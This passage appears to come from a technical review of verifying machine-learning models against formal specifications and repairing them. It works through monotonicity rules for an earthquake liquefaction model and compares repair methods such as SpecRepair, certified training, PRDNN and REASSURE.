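x₃ + x₄ + x₃x₄, with both variables between −1 and 1.

The function never falls as x₃ grows, because its slope in x₃ is 1 + x₄, which is at least zero. But the pair term x₃x₄ falls as x₃ grows whenever x₄ is negative, so checking each term separately would reject the function even though it is monotone. A failed check of one tree or term is therefore not a counterexample for the whole model, and the engineer still has to run the direct check or look for a pair of sites that violates monotonicity.

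This matters for the table entry that counts the unconstrained EBM as breaking B. Kumar bases that entry on the 272 falling segments in the model's shaking curve, which the pair tables could in principle offset. Sampling supports the entry, however, because the unconstrained EBMs broke the rule at 116 of the 120 sample sites where Kumar varied the shaking.

### Comparison with grid tests and SHAP

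The grid test missed the violations of rule C because its 200 distance values are 3.29/199 ≈ 0.0165 kilometres apart. The violations all lie between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres, and the nearest grid values are 2.496 and 2.513. Kumar also ran four coarser grids, with 30 to 150 values per feature, and by the same arithmetic each of them skips this range too. Only 32.6 million of the 200-value grid's 1.6 billion points met the conditions of C.

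A tester can improve on an even grid by placing extra cases just beyond a limit, as software testers often do. A few thousand points at 2.501 kilometres and 0.33 g might well have found the fault. To be certain of hitting a strip 5 metres wide, an even grid would need about 660 distances, but nobody knows the width of such a strip in advance.

Kumar also compared the solver with SHAP, a widely used method that divides a single prediction into contributions from each feature. The test case was another counterexample to A, with groundwater at 5.65 metres and a 91% probability of spreading. SHAP gave these contributions to the score:

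| Feature | Value at the site | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

An engineer could easily accept this explanation, since strong shaking and a fairly steep slope are good reasons to expect spreading. Groundwater, the feature that makes the prediction a violation, ranks last. The explanation is accurate, since the model breaks the rule because deep groundwater has so little influence on its score. But SHAP doesn't take the rule into account, so only someone who already had the 5-metre limit in mind would notice the problem.

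SHAP did better on rule B. In a plot of all the test sites, the contribution of shaking drops sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g, and earlier work had used such plots to discover the inverted trend. These plots can suggest which rules to check, but they cannot establish that a rule holds because they cover only the sites plotted.

### The cost in accuracy

The constraints lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 13.2 percentage points. Across ten divisions of the data into training and test sets, accuracy averaged 83.2% without constraints and 67.4% with them, so the drop was not an accident of one division.

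To see whether other settings would avoid the loss, Kumar trained 33 variants with different tree depths, numbers of trees and numbers of pair tables. The 16 unconstrained variants were between 74.0% and 84.2% accurate, and the 17 constrained ones between 67.2% and 70.5%. No variant was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. Compliance here means only rule B, which Kumar checked at the 120 sample sites. That check is sufficient for B because the training constraint guarantees the rule in the constrained variants, and a failure at a sample site is a real violation. For A, C and D, Kumar ran the solver on only a few representative models. The comparison also covers only one kind of fix, so it does not show that an accurate and compliant model is impossible.

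Hsiao and colleagues tried a different fix, which reduced accuracy less. They edited their trained EBM by hand, replacing the curves for groundwater and shaking with smooth monotone ones and the curve for distance with a single step. In the tables for pairs of these features, they replaced only the cells that differed strongly from what the new curves implied. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.0%. However, they did not formally check the edited model, and it may well break rule B. They left the table for elevation and shaking unchanged, although it influenced the original model's predictions more than any other term.

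The hand-edited EBM's AUC, which measures how well a model ranks risky cases above safe ones, fell from 0.88 to 0.80, a loss of about 9%. Monotone constraints usually lower AUC much less. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained boosting models on five public datasets about loan defaults and bankruptcies. Constraints lowered AUC by at most 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on the large datasets.

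The choice of constraints probably explains much of the difference. Koklev constrained a feature only where economic reasoning and the training data agreed on the direction. In Christchurch, the constraint on shaking contradicts the data. The training algorithm may add to the loss, since constraints can eliminate all the candidate splits at a node and leave trees too shallow, according to XGBoost's documentation. But this effect is unlikely to account for 13 points. On a census dataset, Auguste and colleagues' less restrictive method reduced the prediction error by at most 1%.

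If missing soil data are the main cause, more constraints or rounds of checking will not recover the accuracy. Adding soil type as a feature might, because the model could then classify the stable sites correctly without predicting that stronger shaking lowers the risk.

### How close the last model came

The fully constrained EBM may violate rule A by more than the thin margin Kumar describes. Kumar bases that description on a counterexample with a score of 0.012, but a solver stops at the first counterexample it finds, which need not be the worst. The 0.012 is therefore only a lower limit on how far the EBM's score can rise above zero. Scores can vary widely, as in the three counterexamples to A that Kumar reports for the unconstrained XGBoost model, which scored 0.065, 1.405 and 2.31.

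The worst case is easy to compute if the model is monotone in all four features. The following derivation is not in Kumar's paper. Take any site in the domain with groundwater deeper than 5 metres. Raise the groundwater to just below the 5-metre mark, at a depth written 5⁺, move the site to the free edge, and increase the slope and the shaking to their maximum. None of these changes can lower the score, so

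f(w, d, s, p) ≤ f(5⁺, 0, 10.5, 0.57) = M.

The worst case is therefore at one corner of the region that A covers, so evaluating the model once, at that corner, is enough to check the rule. A holds if M ≤ 0 and fails otherwise. Rules C and D can each be checked at one corner in the same way. This works only if the whole score is monotone, including the pair tables. Kumar proved monotonicity for shaking, and the same term-by-term check could confirm it for the other three features.

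The corner also provides a fix that would satisfy all four specifications. If the engineer lowers the constant β₀ by M, the highest score in the region of A becomes exactly zero, so A holds. Rule B still holds because both scores in every comparison fall by the same amount. Rules C and D still hold because scores that were zero or negative only get lower.

The drawback is that every site with a score above zero and up to M changes from "spreading" to "no spreading". The study does not report how many such sites there are. If M is close to 0.012, there may be hardly any. But the corner combines a 10.5% slope with the strongest shaking right at the river's edge, so M could be large even if no real site has this combination.

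Lowering the constant far enough produces a model that predicts "no spreading" everywhere. A simpler version gives every site a score of −1. It satisfies A, C and D because its score is never positive, and B because its score never changes. Kumar does not discuss this model, but 4,236 of the 7,291 sites did not spread, so it is right about 58% of the time. The fully constrained EBM is about 9 percentage points more accurate than this model, and the unconstrained XGBoost model is about 24 points more accurate.

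Such a useless model passes because none of the four rules requires it to predict spreading. An engineer could exclude it with a fifth rule, such as one requiring the model to predict spreading wherever groundwater is very shallow and shaking is very strong. But only two of the 35 Christchurch training sites with those conditions spread, so the rule would conflict with the recorded outcomes at the other 33.

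## How can counterexamples be used to retrain a model?

Engineers can add training data based on the counterexamples or change the training loss so that violations increase it. Pulina and Tacchella added such data for a neural network in 2010, and Kumar later suggested the same approach but did not try it. Neither method guarantees that the new model will meet its specification, so only re-verification can show whether the fix worked. Training lowers an average loss, and Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *REGLO* that a loss term for violations may not reach zero.

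### Where the correct labels come from

To train on a counterexample, an engineer needs the correct output for it, which the specification may not provide. Kumar's groundwater rule does provide it, because any site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres must get the label "no spreading". The shaking rule only requires that one score not exceed another, and many pairs of labels satisfy that.

A simulator that generates the inputs can also supply their labels. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) did this in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* for a network that finds cars in road images. Their generator pasted up to three cars onto a photograph of a road and adjusted the brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. Because the generator placed the cars, their exact positions were available as labels. An image counted as a counterexample if the network's precision (the share of its detections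 that were correct) or its recall (the share of cars it found) was below 75%.

The network had 98% precision and recall on 750 ordinary test images, yet random sampling found a counterexample about every 30 seconds. Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 counterexamples, added half to the 1,500 training images and kept the other half for testing. Across several test sets of counterexamples, retraining raised average precision from 60% to 74%. Cropping, flipping and blurring the existing images, the usual way to enlarge a training set, raised it to only 65%. But they did not test a network trained on 750 new images that weren't selected as counterexamples, so some of the gain may have come simply from having more images.

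An "error table" listed the properties of each counterexample. One pattern in the table was that the network missed white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads. Sampling guided by such a table found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) includes the same method.

In some applications the specification itself determines the label, at least closely enough. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, give the example of a database index, which takes a key and predicts the position of its record in a sorted table. Users can also search for keys that are not in the table, and there are infinitely many of those. But every such key k has a place between two existing neighbours, K[i] and K[i+1]. If DB gives the true positions and ε is the permitted error,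 the rule is

DB(K[i]) − ε ≤ f(k) ≤ DB(K[i+1]) + ε.

When the verifier returns a key that breaks this rule, the program looks up the neighbours and assigns a correct position.

If the specification allows many outputs, the program can choose the permitted output nearest to the model's own. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the network

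N(x) = 2 − max(0, 2x + 8) + 5·max(0, −3x − 7)

and the rule that the output must not be positive when x ≤ 0. The verifier finds x = −3, where N(x) = 10. The nearest permitted output is 0, so the pair (−3, 0) joins the training data. This choice changes the model as little as possible, but it puts the label exactly on the limit, where even a small fitting error breaks the rule again.

The new labels can also contradict the old ones. Zavatteri and colleagues used people's judgements to train networks to rate how appropriate a household robot's actions are. One rule required mopping to be rated the least appropriate action when a child is within 0.6 metres. This condition held in only about 2% of the data, but in three quarters of those cases people had rated some other action lower. Like the shaking rule in Christchurch, this rule contradicted much of the data it applied to. Accuracy fell only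 slightly here because so few examples were involved.

For individual fairness, the label for a counterexample can come from a real person's record. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) takes a person from the training data and searches for a version of them with different sensitive attributes, such as gender, that gets the opposite decision. Individual fairness requires the same decision for both, so the person's recorded outcome can also label the altered version. *FETA* uses retraining to make the model fairer, but relies on a separate procedure at prediction time for the guarantee.

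### Sampling around counterexamples

Adding one corrected counterexample to thousands of training examples barely changes the average loss. Most verifiers also stop at the first counterexample, which may be an outlier. Wei and colleagues therefore modified their verifier to return several counterexamples from different parts of the domain. Their system, Ouroboros, then samples more points around each one. Before each full check, Ouroboros tests the network on counterexamples from earlier rounds and resumes training if the network still fails on them.

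The table compares Ouroboros with a simple loop that only adds the counterexamples. The last two columns give accuracy on ordinary test data for a network trained without any rule and for the verified network.

| Task and rule | Simple loop | Ouroboros | Accuracy, no rule | Accuracy, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of memory objects: at most one category off | 175 s | 25 s | 86.0% | 87.6% |
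| Number of rows a query returns: monotone | 114 s | 43 s | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Storage delay: monotone in queue length | 90 s | 47 s | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Set membership: at most 2.5% false positives | over 600 s | 474 s | 99.9% | 99.5% |

These rules barely reduced accuracy, probably because they agree with the data, unlike the rules in the robot and earthquake examples. The set-membership network also shows that a model can score well on test data and still have a high false-positive rate. Without the rule, it scored 99.9% on test data but had a false-positive rate of 56.2% in a separate measurement. The verified version's rate was 2.2%.

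Wei and colleagues ran the database index as a fifth task, but the network passed the first check and needed no repair. A conventional learned index built from simple models also performed far better. Its largest error was 8 positions, compared with 906 for the verified network, and it answered a query in 41 nanoseconds instead of 351 microseconds. Part of the network's query time was spent moving data to and from a graphics processor.

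### Penalties

A penalty needs no label. It only requires a number that says how badly an output breaks the rule. If vᵢ is the violation at the stored counterexample xᵢ, positive when the model breaks the rule there and zero or negative otherwise, the new loss is

task loss + μ · Σ max(0, vᵢ),

where the weight μ sets how much violations matter relative to accuracy. Wei and colleagues use such a term when they don't know the right label. For the rule that f(x) must be below 10 whenever x is below 10, an output of 20 at x = 5 adds max(0, 20 − 10) = 10 to the loss. Training then lowers the output towards 10, without anyone having to decide what it should be.

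For a single inequality a ≤ b, the violation is a − b. A *differentiable logic* specifies how to combine several violations when a rule contains "and" or "or". The combined violation must change smoothly enough for gradient-based training to reduce it.

One ACAS Xu property shows how two of these logics differ. It requires that "clear of conflict", with score y₁, never have the highest of the five scores when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This means that y₁ ≤ y₂ or y₁ ≤ y₃ or y₁ ≤ y₄ or y₁ ≤ y₅. Suppose the scores are 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0. All four inequalities then fail, by 1, 2, 4 and 5.

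The first logic takes the smallest violation for "or" and the largest for "and". Here it gives 1, and training changes only y₁ and its closest competitor, y₂. DL2, which Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, sets any negative violations to zero, then multiplies the violations for "or" and adds them for "and". It gives 1 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, and training changes all five scores. Both logics give zero exactly when the output obeys the rule. A weakness of multiplication is that the gradient becomes very small when two alternatives are both nearly satisfied but neither inequality holds yet. If each misses by 0.01, the product is only 0.0001.

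### SpecRepair

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, built a complete repair loop around a penalty that uses the smallest-and-largest logic. It works as follows.

1. An optimizer serves as the falsifier and searches the domain of each property for the input with the largest violation. Stopping at the first violation would save time, but repairs succeeded more often when the optimizer continued to the worst one.
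2. Each counterexample gets its own penalty weight μ, which starts at 1. Training resumes from the current weights, on the original data with the new loss.
3. The program runs the network on the stored counterexamples. It doubles μ for each one that still breaks the rule and trains again, until none does.
4. The optimizer searches the changed network. If it finds new counterexamples, the program returns to step 2.
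5. If the search finds nothing, a verifier checks the network. A proof ends the repair, and a counterexample sends the program back to step 2. The verifier usually runs only once.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with DL2 and with the method of Dong and colleagues, which also changes a network in response to a verifier's counterexamples. The table gives the number of successful repairs and, in brackets, the median accuracy of the repaired networks. Each image case concerned robustness to small changes in a single image.

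| Method | ACAS Xu, 36 cases | Handwritten digits, 100 cases | Colour images, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 (99.5%) | 100 (96.0%) | 88 (69.6%) |
| Dong and colleagues | 29 (87.6%) | 84 (97.3%) | not supported |
| DL2 | 3 (93.4%) | 10 (91.9%) | 100 (61.8%) |

All 28 successful repairs on ACAS Xu concern only the property described above, which accounted for 33 of the 36 cases. None of the three methods repaired the other three cases, one of which combined five properties. Accuracy here means agreement with the original network on random inputs, because the training data are not public.

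The original network for colour images was only 58.6% accurate, so the extra training improved it regardless of the penalty. Its accuracy figures therefore do not measure how much the repair itself reduces accuracy. For handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.0% when SpecRepair made the network robust around one image, and to 93.1% when it did so for ten images at once.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suspect that DL2 did poorly on two of the benchmarks because of features of the program other than its logic. The program used a fixed task loss and stopped only after a large number of iterations. The results therefore do not show that DL2's logic is worse. A fair comparison would change only the logic and keep the search, data and stopping rule the same.

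These results date from 2021. The verifier returned "unknown" in two of the ACAS Xu cases, and SpecRepair ran out of time in six others. Verifiers have since become much faster, so the final check is less likely to be the obstacle for networks of this size, although faster verification doesn't help if the retraining fails.

### Raising a penalty until the verifier accepts

A penalty can also apply to random points instead of stored counterexamples. Liu, Han and colleagues used such a penalty to encourage monotonicity in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020). At each training step, they drew 1,024 random inputs and penalized the square of any negative slope with respect to a feature that should only raise the output. After training, they ran a verifier. If it could not prove monotonicity, they multiplied the penalty's weight λ by 10 and trained again.

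With this penalty alone, the network always ended up with a slope slightly below zero somewhere. A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests why. Suppose that lowering the slope s reduces the task loss at a constant rate g. For negative s, training then minimizes

g·s + λ·s²,

which is smallest at s = −g/(2λ). Multiplying λ by 10 makes the violation ten times smaller but never removes it. Liu and colleagues therefore added a small safety margin. If the penalty starts as soon as the slope falls below a positive value b, the minimum moves to s = b − g/(2λ), which is positive once λ is large enough. SpecRepair's penalty does not square the violation, so in the same calculation any μ greater than g is enough to bring the violation to zero.

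The resulting networks were slightly more accurate than other monotone models. On a dataset for predicting reoffending they reached 68.8%, compared with 68.5% for XGBoost with monotone constraints. On chest X-rays they reached 66.3%, compared with 64.4% for XGBoost. Every model in the comparison was monotone, so the figures do not show how much requiring monotonicity reduced accuracy. A very large λ sometimes made training fail, so Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate until it succeeded.

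### The booster-fixer method

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) turn each counterexample into a constraint that the next model must satisfy, which is stricter than a penalty. Their classifiers detect spam and malicious websites, which attackers alter to avoid detection. Each model is a list of clauses such as "if the site does not use WebAssembly and has fewer than 1.5 web workers, add −1.99". The model classifies a site as malicious if the values of the clauses that apply to it add up to zero or more. Any tree ensemble can take this form, with one clause per leaf.

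Training alternates between a booster and a fixer. The booster adds a tree to improve the model's accuracy, without regard to the rules. The fixer then repairs the enlarged model before the booster adds the next tree.

In one example, adding web workers (programs that run in the background of a web page) must never lower a site's suspicion score, because sites that secretly mine cryptocurrency use many of them. The verifier finds that a site with one worker gets a higher score than an otherwise identical site with three. The fixer then adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the clauses that apply to the one-worker and three-worker sites. It replaces the model's hard thresholds with smooth curves so that gradients exist, trains for one pass through the data, and moves the resulting parameters to the nearest values that satisfy all the constraints collected so far. It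 then restores the thresholds and calls the verifier again.

The constraint covers every input to which the counterexample's clauses apply, so it rules out a region of violations. It does not establish the rule everywhere, and training can move the thresholds, so the guarantee still comes from the verifier's final check. The procedure may report failure if the constraints contradict each other.

Chen and colleagues call their rules global robustness properties because they apply to all inputs, including ones unlike the test data. Besides monotonicity, they define four:

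- Stability: changing one given feature, by any amount, changes the score by at most a constant c.
- High confidence: if the model is, for example, at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing features that are cheap to alter cannot make it look harmless.
- Redundancy: to hide such an input, an attacker must change features from every one of several groups of cheap features.
- Small neighbourhood: if no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, the score changes by at most c·ε.

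For the high-confidence rule, the fixer uses a stronger but simpler constraint: changes to the cheap features can never lower a score by more than 3.89. A probability of 98% corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89, so an input that starts at or above that score stays at zero or more and still counts as malicious.

One example is a classifier for Twitter spam accounts that provably satisfies five specified properties. Its true-positive rate was 5.4% lower than that of an ordinary XGBoost model, and its false-positive rate was 0.1% higher. An attacker who can exploit the ordinary model's faults may well reduce its detection rate by more than 5.4%, so results on ordinary test data probably overstate how much worse the verified classifier would perform in practice.

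### Training on worst-case bounds

The penalties described so far act on individual inputs. *Certified training* instead uses bound propagation to bound the output over a whole region of inputs, and adds a penalty based on that bound to the loss. If the rule requires f(x) ≤ c and U is the upper bound on the output, the penalty is proportional to max(0, U − c). When U is at most c, the bound proves that the model satisfies the rule throughout the region.

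A variant of the small network used earlier shows why this makes verification easier and why it can reduce accuracy:

f(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], with the rule f(x) ≤ 1.

Suppose the data follow the absolute value of x, so ordinary training gives a = b = 1. The model satisfies the rule, but its interval bound is a + b = 2. With a large enough weight on the added term, certified training reduces a and b until a + b = 1, for instance to ½ each. A quick interval computation then proves the rule, but every prediction is half as large as it should be, even though the original model already satisfied the rule. Linear bounds would have avoided this error because they prove f(x) ≤ 1 for the original weights, but they take more computation at every training step.

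Certified training can severely reduce accuracy on larger networks. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, cite a finding that it raises provable accuracy but drastically lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which they say limits its practical use. The loss depends on the task. The handwritten-digit network that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired was trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training, and was 97.8% accurate. It still violated robustness around at least 100 images, so this kind of training doesn't remove the need for a check either.

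Training can make the check more likely to finish. Most of the checks on the provably trained image classifiers in the 2026 competition finished.

Bounds over large regions are harder to train against. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier method, ART, would guarantee global properties if its bound-based loss reached zero, but that it never did in ART's experiments. Wei and colleagues compared bound-based training with adding counterexamples on a database index with 145,000 keys. Adding counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours, while bound-based training timed out after 24 hours without producing one. The comparison used a single network with only one input, where a few well-chosen points can cover the domain. Sampling covers much less of the domain when there are thousands of inputs, as in image recognition.

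### Does the model learn more than the listed points?

A retrained network might give the right answer on every stored counterexample and still fail on similar inputs. Dreossi and colleagues tested for this with images held out of training. In a second experiment, they repeated the cycle several times. After the first round, precision on held-out counterexamples rose from 70% to 82% and recall from 80% to 92%. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not fall. The network had therefore learned something general about the kind of image it used to get wrong.

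The generator then found a second batch of counterexamples, on which the improved network's precision was only 59%. After a second round of retraining, it found a third batch, on which precision was 53%. These scores are low because each batch contains only images that the current network gets wrong. The first batch took about 6 hours to find, the second 14 and the third 26. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance. It suggests that errors were becoming rarer, although a search in the wrong places can also take longer.

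Zavatteri and colleagues ran a verifier in every round, so their loop could end with a proof. All 30 runs did, after 2 to 136 rounds. In one run they describe in detail, the proof came in round 22. Of the 21 earlier rounds, 20 produced 50 counterexamples, the most the program would collect, so the count showed no progress until the end. The limit may have hidden a decline, and the count could also vary by chance because each round trained a new network from random weights. The slowest run took more than 14 hours and raised the error on test data from 0.060 to 0.161, which suggests that adding points over many rounds can distort a model well beyond the region the rule covers.

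The successful SpecRepair runs show that training on a small set of the worst points can be enough for a whole region to pass a formal check.

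## Can a fix guarantee that the specification holds?

Some fixes come with a proof that the changed model satisfies a stated property. They correct each prediction as the model makes it, build limits into the model, or compute new weights that satisfy the property by construction. The proof may cover the whole domain, one region of it, or only a list of inputs. Many methods called "provable" cover only a region or a list, which is less than the specification requires.

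### Correcting each prediction

The simplest guarantee comes from a clamp, a line of code that limits the model's output. Kumar suggested one for the groundwater rule. The clamped score would be

f*(x) = min(f(x), 0) if w > 5, and f*(x) = f(x) otherwise.

The clamp satisfies the rule at every input for any model f, and takes almost no time to compute. It would also have completed Kumar's published cycle, although the paper does not show this. The fully constrained EBM already satisfied the other three rules, and the clamp preserves them. Rules C and D set upper limits, and the clamp never raises a score. Rule B compares two sites with the same groundwater depth, so the clamp applies to both or to neither, and it never reverses the order of their scores.

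Other clamps can break a rule that the model used to satisfy. Suppose a new rule capped the score at zero for shaking above 0.5 g. A site that scores 1 at 0.49 g would then score 0 at 0.51 g, which violates the existing shaking rule. A clamp also doesn't correct the underlying error. A site with groundwater at 4.99 metres keeps its old score, so the prediction can jump when the groundwater crosses 5 metres.

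A fixed clamp can't enforce monotonicity, because the permitted output at one input depends on the outputs at others. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), solve this with a tool called COMET. It leaves the trained network as it is and replaces each prediction with the value of a *monotonic envelope*. For features that should only raise the output, the upper envelope is

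fᵘ(x) = the largest f(x′) over all x′ that equal x except that the monotone features may be lower.

If a monotone feature of x grows, the set of candidates x′ grows too, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The upper envelope is therefore monotone even if f is not. The lower envelope takes the smallest value over higher inputs. In one illustration, over part of its range, a network predicts lower prices for houses with more rooms. The upper envelope gives a three-room house the two-room price, and the lower envelope gives it the four-room price.

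COMET calls a solver for every prediction. The search is fairly small because only the monotone features can vary, and it added a few seconds per prediction on a dataset of cars' fuel consumption. On the same data, finding the worst violating pair in the whole domain took 48 minutes. Up to half of the cars had a counterexample, yet the envelope hardly changed the mean squared error on test data, which was 9.33 before and between 9.19 and 9.63 afterwards, depending on which features had to be monotone.

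The guarantee covers every input, but only if the solver finishes each time. Waiting a few seconds for the solver is acceptable for a loan application but far too long for an aircraft controller. For Kumar's tree ensemble, an envelope for shaking would take much less computation. The score changes only where the shaking crosses one of the trees' thresholds, so trying one value in each interval between thresholds would be enough. Neither paper tests this approach.

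### Limits inside the network

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, put the clamp inside the network and train its limits. A large network h turns the input into features, and two small models a and b compute a lower and an upper limit for each feature. A linear final layer g then computes the output:

f(x) = g(max(a(x), min(b(x), h(x)))).

The solver can ignore h, because g only receives features within the limits. If no features within the limits can break the rule, the full network obeys it. The difficulty of the check therefore depends on a, b and g, which can stay simple even if h is very deep. However, the solver also has to allow for feature values that h never produces, so the limits may be tighter than necessary.

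This architecture guarantees nothing before training. During training, the solver looks for pairs of inputs that break the rule, and a penalty on these pairs changes the weights. A final stage then adjusts only a, b and g until the solver proves that no violating pair is left. SMiLE therefore runs its own verify-fix-verify cycle on a simplified version of the network. If it stops early, it still returns an upper bound on the largest violation. In the experiments, the solver completed the proof for every model.

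The first experiment enforced monotonicity on nine curves of the form x + α sin(ωx), eight of which fall in places. The second concerned global robustness for a network that decides whether a handwritten digit is a zero. For every possible image, changing each pixel by at most δ had to change the score by at most ε. A prediction with a score below −ε or above ε is then certain to stay the same under any such change, with no further computation. The table gives results for δ = 0.1, the largest change tested. CROWN-IBP is a form of certified training.

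| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.6% | 66.8% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| SMiLE | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.6% |

About one digit in ten is a zero, so a model that always answers "not a zero" would score about 90% in all three columns. SMiLE's certified accuracy is hardly better than that. Its advantages are its wider guarantee and its speed. It classified and certified the test images in 0.03 seconds, while CROWN-IBP took 11.2 seconds because it has to compute new bounds for each image.

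The third experiment enforced fairness in predicting reoffending, law school admission and crime rates. Changing only a person's race could change the score by at most ε. The models were more accurate than those produced by CertiFair, a method by Khedr and Shoukry, and their measured fairness was similar or better. But the guarantee can be weak. For law school admission, ε ranged from 1 to 5. With ε = 5, two applicants who differ only in race may have scores of −2.5 and 2.5, which correspond to probabilities of 8% and 92%.

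### Why changing one layer is easier

Methods for *provable repair* start from a trained network and compute a small change to its weights. The computation is simplest for the final layer. For a given input, the earlier layers produce fixed features h, and the output is w·h, the sum of each weight times its feature. The output is therefore linear in the weights, even though it is not linear in the network's input, and each required output becomes a linear constraint on the new weights. Minimizing the sum of the squared changes gives a quadratic program, while minimizing the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change gives a linear program, and fast solvers exist for both.

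Take an input with features (1, 2) and a final layer with weights (1, 1). The output is 1 + 2 = 3, and it should be 2. The change with the smallest sum of squares is

Δw = (target − w·h) / (h·h) · h = (−1/5) · (1, 2) = (−0.2, −0.4).

The new weights are (0.8, 0.6), and the output is 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2, as required. But for an input with features (2, 0), the fix lowers the output from 2 to 1.6, although the original output needed no correction.

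The side effect on any other input with features h′ is Δw·h′, which is proportional to h·h′. ReLU features are never negative, so the side effect is zero only if no unit is active for both inputs. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes instead gives the weights (1, 0.5). This leaves the output for (2, 0) at 2 but lowers the output for (0, 2) from 2 to 1, whereas the first repair lowers it to 1.2. Each repair is the smallest possible by its own measure, but neither measure includes the effect on other inputs.

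These side effects can ruin a network. An early method by Goldberger and colleagues (2020) used a neural-network verifier to find the smallest change to the output layer. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), Fu and Li tested handwritten-digit networks that this method had repaired. All the images chosen for repair got a new label, as intended, but test accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.5% after the repair of one image, to 57.1% after five, and to 6.7% after 25.

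### From listed points to regions

Repairing an earlier layer is harder because its weights change both the values that the units pass on and which units are active. The output is then no longer linear in the weights, and finding a repair is NP-hard even for one layer.

PRDNN, the tool introduced in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), makes two copies of the network. One copy stays frozen and determines which units are active, while the other computes the values. Repairs change only the second copy, so they don't affect which units are active. The output is linear in the weights of any one layer of that copy, so a linear program can find the smallest repair of that layer or prove that none exists.

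The frozen copy also makes it possible to repair whole regions of inputs. In one of their examples, the rule is −0.8 ≤ f(x) ≤ −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network's output falls in a straight line from −0.5 at x = 0.5 to −1 at x = 1, and then stays at −1. The repair cannot move the bend at x = 1, so the output remains a straight line on each side of it. A straight line between two permitted values stays within the limits, so it is enough to constrain the outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Lowering a single weight by 0.2 changes these outputs to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. All three are within the limits, which proves that the rule holds for every x from 0.5 to 1.5.

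In practice, PRDNN can only repair regions with one or two dimensions, because the number of linear pieces grows too quickly. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran three experiments:

- *Listed points.* An image classifier recognized only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult photographs. PRDNN corrected all of them in eight and a half minutes, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points from 93.6%. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on the faulty images alone, took over an hour and lowered accuracy by at least 13 points.
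- *Lines.* Each of 100 lines ran from a clear image of a digit to a foggy version of the same image. The repair guaranteed the right answer for every amount of fog in between. It raised accuracy on other foggy images by 43 points and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 2.4. Well-tuned fine-tuning raised accuracy on foggy images by 60 points and lowered it on clear ones by 3.2, in less than two seconds, but without any guarantee.
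- *Planes.* One ACAS Xu network broke a rule that covers a five-dimensional region. PRDNN repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the region in 21 seconds. Of 5,466 counterexamples outside the repaired set, the new network still got 290 wrong.

In the last experiment, PRDNN's guarantee held on all ten repaired slices, but the network still violated the original specification elsewhere, so the proof for the repaired inputs did not prove the specification as a whole. The repair broke none of 5,466 inputs that the network had previously handled correctly, while fine-tuning broke 650.

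### Local patches

Fu and Li avoid most side effects by leaving the original weights alone. Their method, REASSURE, adds a small network that changes the output only in the linear region around a faulty input. Their example is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

with the rule that the output must lie between 0 and 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6. Both units are active there, so the function in this region is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. One patch that works is

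p(x) = ½ − ½x₁ − x₂.

The patched function is 2.5x₁ − 0.5. Within the region, x₁ runs from 0.2 to 1, so the output runs from 0 to 2.

To confine the patch to its region, REASSURE builds a second function s, which equals 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside. It then adds

ReLU(p + K·s − K) − ReLU(−p + K·s − K)

to the output, where K is at least as large as p can get in either direction. Inside the region, s = 1 and the expression equals p. Where s = 0, both terms are zero and the network is unchanged. If s falls steeply enough, the patch cannot make a correct neighbouring region incorrect.

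Fu and Li compared four ways of correcting misclassified digits. The original network was 98.0% accurate on the test images.

| Images repaired | REASSURE | Retraining | Fine-tuning | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 67.0% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 81.9% | 96.1% |

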